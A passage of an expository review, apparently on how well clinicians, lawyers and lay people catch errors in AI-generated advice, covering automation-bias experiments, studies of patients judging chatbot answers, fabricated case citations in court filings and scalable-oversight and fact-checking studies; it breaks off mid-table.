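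Without the AI, the three residents gave 30 ratings of these harmless spots and were certain in 19 of them that there was no aneurysm. The neuroradiologists were also certain in 19 of their 30. With the AI's marks on the screen, the residents' figure fell to 7, while the neuroradiologists' stayed at 19. The board-certified radiologists went from 18 to 14, which could easily be chance. The residents also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the AI, up from 9 without it.

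Of the three groups, the residents benefited most from the tool, although it also misled them most. The share of real aneurysms they found rose from 69% to 100% with the tool, while the other two groups already found more than 90% without it.

False alarms would be common in ordinary use. Kim and colleagues estimate that a typical tool would raise a false alarm in about 16% of scans if 2% of the people scanned have an aneurysm. They did not test what happens when the AI misses an aneurysm, which may mislead readers more than a false alarm does. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer.

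In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 259 medical students and primary care doctors in Sweden 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each. Participants had to decide whether the ear was normal, had fluid behind the eardrum or had an acute infection. Immediately afterwards, they saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities for each diagnosis that supposedly came from an AI. One of the researchers had made up these probabilities, which pointed to the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and the wrong one for three.

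The table shows what happened on those three photographs.

| Clinical experience | Right without AI | Right with wrong AI advice | Share of right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | about 58% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | about 55% |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | about 52% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | about 47% |

Every group lost between 15 and 20 points, and the most experienced doctors lost the most. Hedman and colleagues nevertheless write that wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced doctors. They base this on a ratio they call automation bias, which works out as the number of right answers that people abandoned after a wrong suggestion, divided by the number they kept. The ratio was 174 to 148, or about 1.2, for all participants and 0.9 for the most experienced doctors. They count only values above 1 as a sign that the AI misled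 people, but a ratio of 0.9 means that these doctors gave up nearly half of their right answers.

The last column of the table converts the ratios into shares. By this measure, experience made people slightly harder to mislead. The most experienced doctors still lost more percentage points than the students because they started with more right answers.

When the AI was right and they had at first been wrong, the most experienced doctors corrected about 60% of their errors, compared with about 48% for the students. They were better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, not simply more stubborn. However, all of this depends on three hard photographs. Without AI, participants had been right on 41% of them, compared with 67% of the others.

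Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, used a real AI that had done well on laboratory images but was right on only 12 of the 21 hospital examinations in the study. The participants were 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones (radiographers take X-rays). Each looked at three examinations of the arm or hand and judged whether anything was wrong. They first gave their own answer, then saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally saw the AI's diagnosis with its confidence as a percentage.

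When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3. Students also reported changing their minds more often after seeing the diagnosis, in 33% of cases compared with 19%. The radiographers' caution doesn't seem to have stopped them benefiting from correct advice, since they gained 14.7 points when the AI was right and the students gained 13.0. But the differences in accuracy between the two groups were not statistically significant. The losses are much smaller than those in the mammogram experiment, perhaps because participants could tell that this AI was unreliable, as both groups' trust in it fell during the study.

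The remaining two studies are small, so their counts are more informative than their percentages. In *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) had four experts and 18 non-experts judge videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can develop into cancer. They report that experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to change a right answer to a wrong one even though the AI supported the right one, and suggest algorithm aversion as the reason.

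This finding rests on 11 decisions, too few to show a reliable difference between experts and non-experts. In these decisions, five by experts and six by non-experts, someone changed a right answer to a wrong one even though the AI had agreed with the right answer. The difference between the groups looks large as a share of all the answers they changed when the AI was right, because experts changed only 21 and non-experts 76. But experts had started with 183 right answers that the AI agreed with, and non-experts with 457, and each group changed fewer than 3% of these to wrong ones.

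Sticking to a wrong answer was a much more common way of rejecting correct advice. Experts did this in 41 of 57 cases (72%) and non-experts in 113 of 183 (62%), which is consistent with experts being harder to persuade. Experts were no harder to mislead, though. When the AI was wrong, they abandoned 5 of 18 right answers and non-experts abandoned 15 of 52, just under 30% for both. One reason may be that the groups were not very different. The experts had treated an average of 33 cases in their careers and the non-experts 19, and without AI they were right in 71% and 68% of their decisions.

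*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a much sharper contrast. Its 21 participants, about half of whom had finished their medical training, read real children's records and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For some records, an AI tool underlined relevant passages and suggested a conclusion. When the suggestion was wrong, the trainees got none of their four decisions right, while the trained clinicians got four of six right. When the suggestion was right, the trainees got 11 of 16 decisions right and the trained clinicians got 9 of 16 right.

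Six of the ten decisions with wrong advice concerned one child. A sentence saying that the child had autism had been left in the record by mistake, but the AI suggested that the child did not have autism. Both trainees who saw this suggestion reached the wrong conclusion, as did two of the four trained clinicians. Among those who read the same record without the AI, three of four trainees were right and neither of the two trained clinicians was. Some people overlooked plain evidence, but these numbers are far too small to show how much training protects against wrong advice.

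### Who gains from AI assistance

A hospital deciding who should use an AI tool needs to know the tool's average effect across all its outputs, right and wrong. The evidence that expertise helps is much weaker on this question.

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), 140 radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 findings on chest X-rays from a set of 324 patient cases, with and without AI. Error was the distance between an estimate and a reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI's effect on individual radiologists ranged from a 1.4-point reduction in error to a 1.3-point increase. Their unaided errors averaged between about 6 and 14 points.

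Years of experience, a subspecialty in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would gain from AI assistance. Yu and colleagues used all three to divide the radiologists into two groups. Those expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points on average, and those expected to gain less improved by 0.09. A perfect predictor would have separated a group that improved by 0.47 points from one that got worse by 0.36. The confidence intervals allow for a moderate difference that the study was too small to detect, but these predictors clearly weren't much use. The AI's accuracy mattered more, and it helped less the further its predictions were from the truth.

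Weaker radiologists in this study appeared to gain most from AI assistance, as might be expected since they have more errors to correct, but the pattern came from regression to the mean. An unusually good or bad result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, because luck contributed to the first result and is unlikely to repeat.

For example, suppose a group of radiologists are equally skilled, each with a true average error of 10 points, and the AI has no effect. Each radiologist first reads a small batch of cases unaided. By luck, half have an average error of 8 and half have an average error of 12. When they then read with the AI, luck is spread evenly over both halves, so each half averages 10. The radiologists who looked weak seem to have improved by 2 points, and those who looked strong seem to have got worse by 2.

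The solution is to split the unaided cases into two batches, using the first only to sort the radiologists and the second as the baseline for measuring the AI's effect.

| | Unaided error, first batch | Unaided error, second batch | Error with AI | Apparent gain from first batch | Gain from second batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked weak | 12 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Looked strong | 8 | 10 | 10 | −2 | 0 |

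The luck that put someone in the "weak" half does not affect the second batch, so the false gain disappears. In the real data, when the same cases served both purposes, each extra point of unaided error went with about 0.36 points of extra gain, a highly significant link. With separate cases, the link was no longer significant. Splitting the cases leaves smaller batches, which measure skill less precisely and so make any true link look weaker. Yu and colleagues adjusted for this too.

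This problem affects studies that rank people by their test results, but not comparisons between residents and specialists or between students and doctors, because luck on the day of the test can't change how long someone has trained. In 2013, Povyakalo and colleagues reported that an older kind of computer aid helped weaker readers of mammograms and hindered the strongest ones. This is plausible, since the strongest readers have few errors to correct and many right answers to lose. But chance can create the same pattern when researchers use the same readings to rank the readers and to measure the aid's effect, so the best evidence would come from using separate cases for each.

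Other studies disagree on whether experts or non-experts gain more from AI. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Nine, including Yu and colleagues' study, found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts by similar amounts. Six found a larger improvement for non-experts, and two found a larger one for experts. This count gives small and large studies equal weight, and some of the nine may have been too small to detect a difference.

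The review also covers 11 studies of behaviour. In four, experts agreed with the AI less often than novices did, and the other seven found no clear relationship between expertise and agreement. Only two studies reported that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice specifically.

Beginners did gain more from AI in cancer imaging. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies in which clinicians read scans with and without AI. With AI, sensitivity rose from 62% to 77% for readers with less than five years of experience, and from 77% to 85% for those with ten years or more. Beginners with AI therefore found about the same share of cancers as experienced readers without it. These estimates are very uncertain, partly because studies often had only one reader at a given experience level.

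Comparisons between specialists and non-specialists can also depend on whether the advice is right or wrong. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up to the chest X-ray experiment, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians only correct advice. Marking the relevant area on the image raised accuracy by 5.7 points for physicians who were not radiologists and by 3.4 points for radiologists. Only the first gain was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the markings helped non-radiologists more. Because the experiment included no wrong advice, it can't show how much accuracy non-specialists would lose by receiving it.

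### Three different quantities

These results seem to conflict mainly because they concern three different things, and a person can do well on one and badly on another. The first is the starting level, how often someone is right without AI. The second is susceptibility, the share of their right answers that they abandon after wrong advice. The third is the gain, the change in their overall accuracy when they use the AI.

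The invented example below compares a specialist with a generalist. For simplicity, it assumes that neither abandons a right answer when the AI agrees with it, that neither corrects an error after wrong advice, and that the AI's errors are independent of theirs.

| | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 90% | 70% |
| Right answers abandoned after wrong advice | 20% | 40% |
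| Own errors corrected after right advice | 50% | 50% |
| Right with an AI that is wrong 10% of the time | 92.7% | 80.7% |
| Right with an AI that is wrong 50% of the time | 83.5% | 63.5% |

With the better AI, the generalist gains 10.7 points and the specialist gains 2.7. The generalist is twice as easy to mislead but gains more because they have three times as many errors for the AI to correct. They still end up 12 points behind the specialist. With the worse AI, both lose exactly 6.5 points, so a researcher who looked only at the change would conclude that expertise made no difference.

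The AI's error rate alone can therefore determine whether a study finds that beginners gain more. Experimenters often choose that rate, which may partly explain why the studies that Jackson and colleagues counted disagree.

On the harmless spots in the brain scans, the residents and the neuroradiologists had the same starting level but very different susceptibility. In the eardrum study, the most experienced doctors had a higher starting level and somewhat lower susceptibility than the students, yet all four groups gained between 10 and 12 points overall. The chest X-ray and mammogram experiments did not include unaided readings, so their results cannot separate starting level from susceptibility.

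Yu and colleagues measured only the gain from AI, and only among radiologists. Susceptibility to wrong AI advice could still differ greatly between a radiologist and a first-year resident, or between a doctor and someone with no medical training. But their result is evidence against using years of experience within a profession to measure how well someone works with AI, which an insurer might be tempted to do.

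Specialists can be good reviewers even if they gain little from AI. In the example, the specialist gains least from the better AI but still makes the right final decision most often. The gain matters most when deciding who should receive a limited number of AI licences. The error that remains afterwards, which depends heavily on the starting level, matters when choosing who should check the AI's output before it reaches a patient.

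### How far the results apply to real clinics

In the chest X-ray and eardrum experiments, people wrote the "AI" advice. This let the researchers choose which cases had wrong advice, but the invented mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than those of a real system.

Wrong advice was also far more common in these experiments than it would be with a good tool. It made up 25% of the suggestions in the chest X-ray experiment, 14% in the eardrum study and 43% in the radiography study, and half of the brain scans contained a false alarm. Lijo's model implies that people who see errors this often have a reason to keep checking, so clinicians could catch a smaller share of errors in practice than these experiments suggest. Cancer was also far more common in the cancer studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed than in screening, affecting about half of the patients on average.

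A study with many participants can still provide little evidence about wrong advice. Hedman and colleagues' study had 259 participants but only three photographs with wrong advice, and each physician in the chest X-ray experiment received wrong advice only twice. The brain scan study had ten false alarms but only three readers at each level, so one unusually trusting resident could have changed the result. The studies in Zhao and colleagues' review also had few readers, with a median of five or six.

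Sánchez reviewed the research in October 2026 and reached a similar judgement about the wider evidence that reliance on AI harms clinicians' performance. This evidence comes from single studies or from designs with important weaknesses, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

None of these experiments affected a patient's care. Participants worked from still images, recorded videos or written records, often online, and could not examine the patient. In a clinic they might be more careful because a mistake could hurt someone, or less careful because they had many more scans to read. They might also act against their own judgement. Two of the radiologists in the brain scan study said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because ignoring it could have legal consequences.

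## Review by people without domain training

Everyone in the experiments on wrong AI advice had at least begun clinical training, but many AI outputs reach people who have none. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of the advice that chatbots give patients, cites a 2026 KFF poll in which 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a clinician. Patients who act on a chatbot's answer without asking anyone else are the only reviewers of that answer.

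### What a lay reviewer can judge

A specialist can compare an output with what they expected it to contain. The clinician who corrected the drafted reply about the stool sample knew that three weeks was too soon. A lay reviewer has no such expectation, but can still judge whether the text is fluent, sounds confident or contradicts itself. However, a language model can write a wrong answer as fluently and confidently as a right one. Contradictions are a better clue, because at least one of the conflicting statements must be false.

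Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well people could answer questions after discussing them with a model. They gave 192 people recruited online four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban (an invented language). Participants first answered each question alone, then discussed it with an OpenAI model from 2023 for as long as they liked. The model had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

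Participants working alone were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. After talking to the model they were right 71% of the time, but they would have reached 75% by accepting its original answer every time. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong, so c·r was about 38%. The overall score implies that they were wrong on about 18% of the questions the model had got right. At those rates, review reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than about 32% of the time, and this model was wrong 25% of the time.

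In 40 of the 72 successes, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together by asking in different ways, or did both. In another 20, the model argued for the right answer this time. So cross-examination can work without any knowledge of the subject. But it depends on the model contradicting itself, and Recchia and colleagues expect it to fail when the model is consistently wrong. It also requires a conversation, because someone who receives a finished letter to approve can only look for contradictions already in the text.

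### Patients and medical answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) studied how lay people judge finished answers. The researchers took real patients' questions from HealthTap, a site where doctors answer them, and had GPT-3, a very old model, answer the same questions. Four doctors then sorted the AI's answers into more and less accurate ones. In the most relevant of three experiments, 96 lay people each read ten answers without knowing who had written them and marked each one as valid or not.

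Lay readers accepted 95% of the accurate AI answers, 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. As reviewers, they would have stopped only 13% of the inaccurate AI answers. They also found the AI's answers, accurate or not, easier to understand than the doctors'. Lay readers may therefore judge answers by how easily they read, though the experiment did not test whether easier reading caused the acceptance.

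These figures may overstate how gullible the participants were, because some of the "inaccurate" answers may have been acceptable. The doctors who sorted the answers knew that an AI had written them. Six other doctors, who rated the AI's and the HealthTap doctors' answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy.

Calling an answer valid is also different from acting on it. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 600 lay people in Germany decided how urgent a case was. Each read one of 27 symptom descriptions written by real patients and chose between emergency care, seeing or calling a doctor, and treating the problem at home. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again.

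ChatGPT's advice made no difference to participants, who chose correctly 54.8% of the time before seeing it and 54.2% afterwards. With Ada, they improved from 53.2% to 64.5%. Ada by itself had solved 19 of the 27 cases (70%), so participants would probably have done even better by always following it.

It is less clear why ChatGPT's advice didn't help. In separate interviews, 24 people used one of the two tools themselves, and some complained of generic answers and too much information. *CARE-Bench* describes a related fault, in which a chatbot mixes home remedies, emergency warnings and follow-up questions so that the reader can't tell what to do. A reviewer without medical knowledge can't easily decide which part of such an answer applies.

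In the trial, the researchers sent ChatGPT each description with a standard question and showed participants the response, so participants did not talk to ChatGPT themselves. A patient at home also has to decide which symptoms to mention, and may leave out the important one. The trial excludes that source of error, so it tests only how people use finished advice.

### When experts do worse than lay people

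Lay people sometimes make better use of an algorithm than experts do. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, compared 301 online workers with 70 professionals in US national security. Everyone guessed a person's weight from a photograph and estimated the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack that year, and that the United Kingdom would formally start leaving the EU before July 2017. They then all saw the same advice and could revise their answers. Some were told the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from people.

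The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice. Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 153 has moved halfway, a weight of 50%. Lay people gave more weight to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, while the professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. The professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the lay people's when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, and about as accurate when it was labelled as coming from people.

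This is the main evidence that expertise can make review worse, but it rests on three forecasts, and three other events could have produced a different result. The advice on Tesla was good, since it gave a 20% chance to an event that didn't happen. The Brexit advice, at 54%, was close to a coin toss. The advice on sanctions was poor. It gave a 12% chance to an event that happened two days before the deadline, so anyone who followed it lost accuracy.

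The two groups differed in more than expertise. All but three of the professionals were men, and the professionals were on average seven years older than the other group. They ignored advice on average across all four tasks, two of which had nothing to do with national security, so a general habit of trusting their own judgement may explain this better than their knowledge of the subject does.

In the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, radiologists were less likely than the other physicians to reject correct advice, possibly because they could look at the image again and see that the advice was correct. Forecasters in 2016 had no evidence that could confirm a probability in that way. Logg and colleagues' result probably applies best to reviewers who can't check the output against evidence and whose own judgement is no better than the AI's. In that position, an expert's knowledge helps little,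 and their confidence may make their decisions much worse.

### Fabricated citations in court filings

Law seems to offer a natural comparison between trained and lay reviewers. Language models sometimes invent court cases, and both lawyers and people representing themselves have filed documents that cite these invented cases. The scholar Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the database contained 1,058 US cases at the start of June, about 60% involving people representing themselves and 40% lawyers. Vaquill, a software vendor, counted 1,492 US entries in October, and 587 of them (39%) named a lawyer.

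The counts do not show whether lawyers check more carefully than self-represented people, because nobody knows how many filings each group wrote with AI. Suppose lawyers had made 100,000 such filings and self-represented people 20,000. The June figures would then mean about 4 cases per 1,000 filings for lawyers and 32 for self-represented people. If the two totals were reversed, the rates would be about 21 for lawyers and 6 for self-represented people.

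Even the true rates would not show who reviews better. The catch rate depends on how many drafts contained an invented case before review, and a lawyer who deletes one leaves no public record. If 50 of every 1,000 lawyers' drafts contained a fabricated citation and 4 of those reached a court, lawyers would be catching 92% of them. If 5 drafts did and 4 reached a court, lawyers would be catching 20%, but the database would look the same. The database also omits fabrications that no judge or opponent noticed, since Charlotin normally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material.

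The labels are imperfect too. In October 2025 an analyst at Stanford CIS downloaded 117 US entries labelled as involving lawyers or their staff, and found that about two concerned people representing themselves. One well-known entry is hard to classify. Michael Cohen, a disbarred lawyer, found three cases with Google's Bard chatbot and sent them to his attorney, who put them in a court filing. Cohen and the attorney each seem to have misunderstood who was supposed to check them. Another of Cohen's lawyers then discovered that the cases didn't exist and told the court. The database lists Cohen as a self-represented litigant, although licensed lawyers represented him.

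The entries show that legal training doesn't guarantee even a basic check. But a careful lay person can search a database to find out whether a case exists, so fabricated cases are a poor test of what legal knowledge adds. Misrepresented cases would be a better test. In *Grant v. City of Long Beach*, a lawyer's brief cited two cases that didn't exist and about a dozen real ones that it badly misdescribed. A lay reviewer with a search engine could have caught the two fabricated cases, but would have had to read and understand the real decisions to catch the misdescriptions.

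### Help from an AI

Defenders of lay review can reply that reviewers need the right support more than training. That support might include an AI to question, a checklist, links to sources, or several colleagues judging the same output.

The most encouraging early result comes from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), an experiment by the AI company Anthropic. Non-experts answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that was often wrong. One set of questions came from exams in many subjects. The other covered short stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

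| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

People working with the model clearly did better than either people or the model alone. However, the results for each task came from only four people. Bowman and colleagues hired five for each task but excluded one from each group who did better than the model without its help, because the experiment needed people who lacked the relevant knowledge or skill. They also told participants the right answer after every question, which real reviewers never learn so quickly.

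Participants sometimes believed false claims that sounded plausible, and pooling their answers did not remove the problem. The four participants' combined answers had the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 exam questions, and 19% of those answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that, on exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations. But Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants did well partly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. That strategy works when the person has knowledge that the model lacks. A lay reviewer of a specialist text rarely has such knowledge, and the advantage shrinks as models improve.

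### Checklists and research

In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave lay reviewers much more time. They recruited 106 freelancers in the UK, who worked through 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read a reasoned answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a checklist of points to look up, written by GPT-4.

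| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's answer | 74% |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's answer and a checklist | 73% |
| Ten people who researched without GPT-4's answer | 73% |

The freelancers spent twenty minutes researching each question, but their answers were no more accurate than the AI's. The research also made them more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements. Someone who finds that the AI quoted a legal rule correctly may take this as support for its conclusion, even though the AI applied the rule incorrectly. The effect persisted in the second group of freelancers, who received a $15 bonus for each right answer.

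The checklists were weak, so the experiment provides only limited evidence about checklists in general. Subject experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to help a non-expert. Specialists could write better checklists for a routine output, such as a standard letter, if they knew where the AI usually goes wrong. Lay reviewers could then apply some of the specialists' knowledge, but only to errors the specialists had foreseen.

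Of the ten people who worked without the AI's answer, two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that hiding the AI's answer helps. But because their scores varied so much, an employer who needs lay reviewers could learn more by testing candidates on real questions than by assuming they are equally able.

### Source links and pooled judgements

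Support worked better on a simpler task. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to judge the accuracy of 1,918 individual sentences from answers by the company's Gemini model. Participants could search the web. The researchers compared the participants' verdicts with those of more careful human raters. They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web and gave a verdict with a confidence level.

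| Who judged the sentences | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One lay rater | 75.1% |
| Majority of several lay raters | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI, with a lay majority for its least confident verdicts | 89.3% |
| The same, with lay raters shown the AI's sources | 91.3% |

Pooling the ratings raised accuracy to only 80.6%. Each sentence had between five and six ratings on average. If five raters are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. The lower figure suggests that people tended to misjudge the same sentences. Adding raters can correct for individual mistakes, but not for a mistake that most of them share, such as believing a common myth.

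The lay raters were most useful when they judged only the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the lay raters' majority judgment was right 71.3% of the time. This arrangement depends on the AI having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong, because the raters never see the sentences it gets wrong with high confidence.

Jain and colleagues also tested what information to show raters on these difficult sentences. Search results with quoted passages raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower accuracy where it was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they reached 86% where the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. Links to sources therefore seem to help lay reviewers most when shown without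 the AI's conclusion. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers had read the AI's whole argument before searching, which may partly explain why their research helped so little.

People can evidently also get better at fact-checking through practice, without studying the subject of each sentence. In a later round with the same pool of people, a single unaided rater was right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%, though some weaker raters may have dropped out. In that round, the quoted sources no longer made a significant difference, and raters were less accurate when shown the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence than when working alone.

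This checking is slow, though. The raters in the first round checked about 25 sentences an hour, so a majority vote took roughly 13 minutes of labour per sentence. At that rate, checking a ten-sentence message to a patient would take over two hours of labour. Even the best arrangement gave the wrong verdict on about one sentence in eleven.

Checking sentences one at a time also misses errors that aren't in any single sentence. Lay raters with good sources could have approved the drafted reply about the stool sample after confirming its three-week figure, without knowing that the type of test mattered.

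## Why qualified reviewers still miss errors

The clinician who corrected the reply about the stool sample had knowledge that a lay reviewer lacks. But in the experiments on wrong AI advice, specialists often accepted the AI's mistakes in their own field, so a reviewer can have the knowledge and still not use it. The draft may steer a reviewer's thinking, the facts they need may be missing, or they may have no time to look. Some reviewers notice an error and leave it uncorrected, and some may lose skill because the AI does most of the work.

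### Starting from a draft

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Suppose a parent writes that a child is vomiting, very thirsty and unusually tired. A doctor who starts from the message alone has to ask what could cause these symptoms, and should consider diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. If the doctor instead starts from a draft about a stomach virus, they only have to ask whether a stomach virus fits, which is easier. It fits well enough, since it also causes vomiting, so the doctor may never consider diabetes.

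For *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 practising primary care physicians 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and "send". Four drafts contained errors. One misspelt the name of a drug, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's ketoacidosis as a stomach bug.

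PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study, reports that for each of the four errors, at least 13 of the 20 physicians failed to fix it. On average they missed two thirds of the errors, so c·r was about one third. Only one physician corrected all four, and the other 19 each sent at least one faulty reply. Yet 15 of the 20 said afterwards that the drafts were safe to use.

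Medical Economics also reports that between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 13 left each error in place, at least four physicians per draft must have changed something else and kept the mistake. An edited draft is therefore poor evidence that anyone checked its content. This is a problem for research on these tools because studies commonly measure how much clinicians change the drafts, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*.

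Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain most of these misses, since primary care physicians learn to recognise the signs of a blood clot. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. They also mention confirmation bias and fatigue from heavy workloads. However, the study had no physicians answer the messages without a draft, so it can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis anyway. The simulation may also exaggerate how readily physicians send drafts unedited, since the scoping review found that clinicians in live pilots used few drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used.

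One possible remedy is to teach doctors how AI fails. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, later published in NEJM AI (2026), reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

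Physicians given unaltered ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given some wrong ones scored 73.3%, a difference of about 14 points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the second group's cases came with wrong recommendations, so the difference on those cases was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the difference may have been larger still for physicians who read a wrong recommendation.

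The trial's abstract attributes the loss to automation bias, but the design can't fully support that claim because no group worked without AI. If the physicians who received errors did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, they must have scored about 62% on the three altered ones. They might have scored the same on those cases without advice, in which case the errors deprived them of useful help but misled no one. Some physicians probably were misled, as people were in the eardrum and brain scan studies, but the trial can't show how much of the 14-point loss this explains. Either way, the training did not enable them to do as well with wrong recommendations as with right ones.

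*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial from June 2026, tested warning signals. Seventy-two physicians trained to use AI diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating from three language models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

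This result is encouraging, though the interval includes gains too small to matter much. Everyone in the trial received the errors, so it can't show how much of the damage the signals undid. The 14-point loss in the earlier trial can't serve as a baseline, because that trial used different physicians and a different model. The signals also depend on other AI models detecting the error, which may be easier when a researcher has inserted it than when it is a mistake that all of the models tend to make.

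*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether reviewers stop trusting a faulty system once they see its mistakes. Each of 105 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, decided whether to give each one a new drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

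They gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled as highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

The physicians' own choices had created evidence that seemed to confirm the labels. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients and about 48% of the others would recover, because more of the first group received the drug. To discover that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare treated with untreated patients in each group. But the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison. In a second experiment the drug had no effect on any patient, and the physicians still failed to realise this.

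Medical knowledge couldn't help much with an invented disease, so these experiments tested how physicians learn from outcomes, not how well they practise medicine. Learning from outcomes is probably harder in a real clinic, where doctors may not find out the results of their decisions for months, if at all.

### Facts that are missing

Finding an omission differs from finding a false statement because the reviewer has to think of the missing fact and then notice that it isn't there. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, suggests that this may make omissions particularly hard to identify.

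AI reviewers are worse at detecting missing facts than added or altered ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested whether a language model would score a flawed clinical note below an otherwise identical note without the flaw. Eight versions of the test gave similar results. The model ranked the pair correctly 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would achieve 50%.

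The same paper collects the published figures for people, which do not show such a gap.

| Task | Share of omissions caught |
|---|---|
| Physicians editing drafted patient messages | About a quarter to a third |
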